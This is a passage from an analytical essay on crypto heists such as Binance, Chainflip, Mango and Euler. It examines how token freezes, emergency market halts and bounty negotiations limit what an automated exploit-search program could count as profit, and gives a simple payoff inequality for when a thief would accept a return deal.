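The Binance figures come from a TRM Labs estimate reported in IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. Four token issuers, including Tether and Circle, froze about $2.67 billion, though Binance's own figure for frozen assets is $2.85 billion. The thief still held ETH and BTC worth about $2.4 billion. No company issues these currencies, so no issuer can freeze them, although the Arbitrum network's Security Council froze 8,426 ETH on that network. Freezing the money keeps the thief from spending it but doesn't automatically return it to Binance.

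A program can read in a token's contract that the issuer can freeze it, but not whether the issuer will do so in time. Chainflip's attacker exchanged the stolen stablecoins in under ten minutes, before Tether and Circle could act. After the Binance theft, the thief borrowed on Aave, and the Argentine news site iProUP reports that Aave's emergency managers froze the relevant markets 46 minutes later.

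A search could reduce its profit estimate using the share of stolen tokens that issuers froze in the past. That average would be a poor guide to an unusual theft, because a $6 billion loss attracts much more attention than a $4 million one. Using it would also mean that the program was no longer strictly mind-blind, as would forecasting voters' responses.

Negotiation is harder to reduce to an average. Eisenberg returned $67 million under a settlement with Mango's DAO. Four days after the attack, he publicly acknowledged the trades and called them legal. The Justice Department wasn't part of the settlement and charged him the following January. Euler offered to let its attacker keep a tenth of the money, then announced a $1 million reward for information leading to an arrest. The attacker returned nearly all of the money within about three weeks of the attack. A profit function that stopped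 at the attack's last block would have counted the full $197 million as a gain.

Chainflip made a similar offer in a public message to its attacker. If the attacker returned 90 percent of the money within about a day, Chainflip would stop its law enforcement efforts. An attacker who cared only about money would accept such an offer if

b × G > s × G − a × L,

where G is the amount stolen, b is the share the attacker may keep by accepting, s is the share they could spend after refusing, a is the chance that somebody catches them and L is what being caught would cost them. With $12.6 million stolen and b at 10 percent, accepting is worth $1.26 million. If the attacker expected to be able to spend 80 percent of the money, or about $10.1 million, they should refuse unless a × L is more than about $8.8 million.

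Chainflip could raise a × L by making the attacker believe that capture was likely. It wrote that "you have made some mistakes in how you conducted this attack" and that police could identify the attacker from data left behind. The attacker had to judge whether Chainflip was bluffing, and Chainflip had to judge what would frighten someone it couldn't identify, and neither could work this out from the state of Chainflip's contracts.
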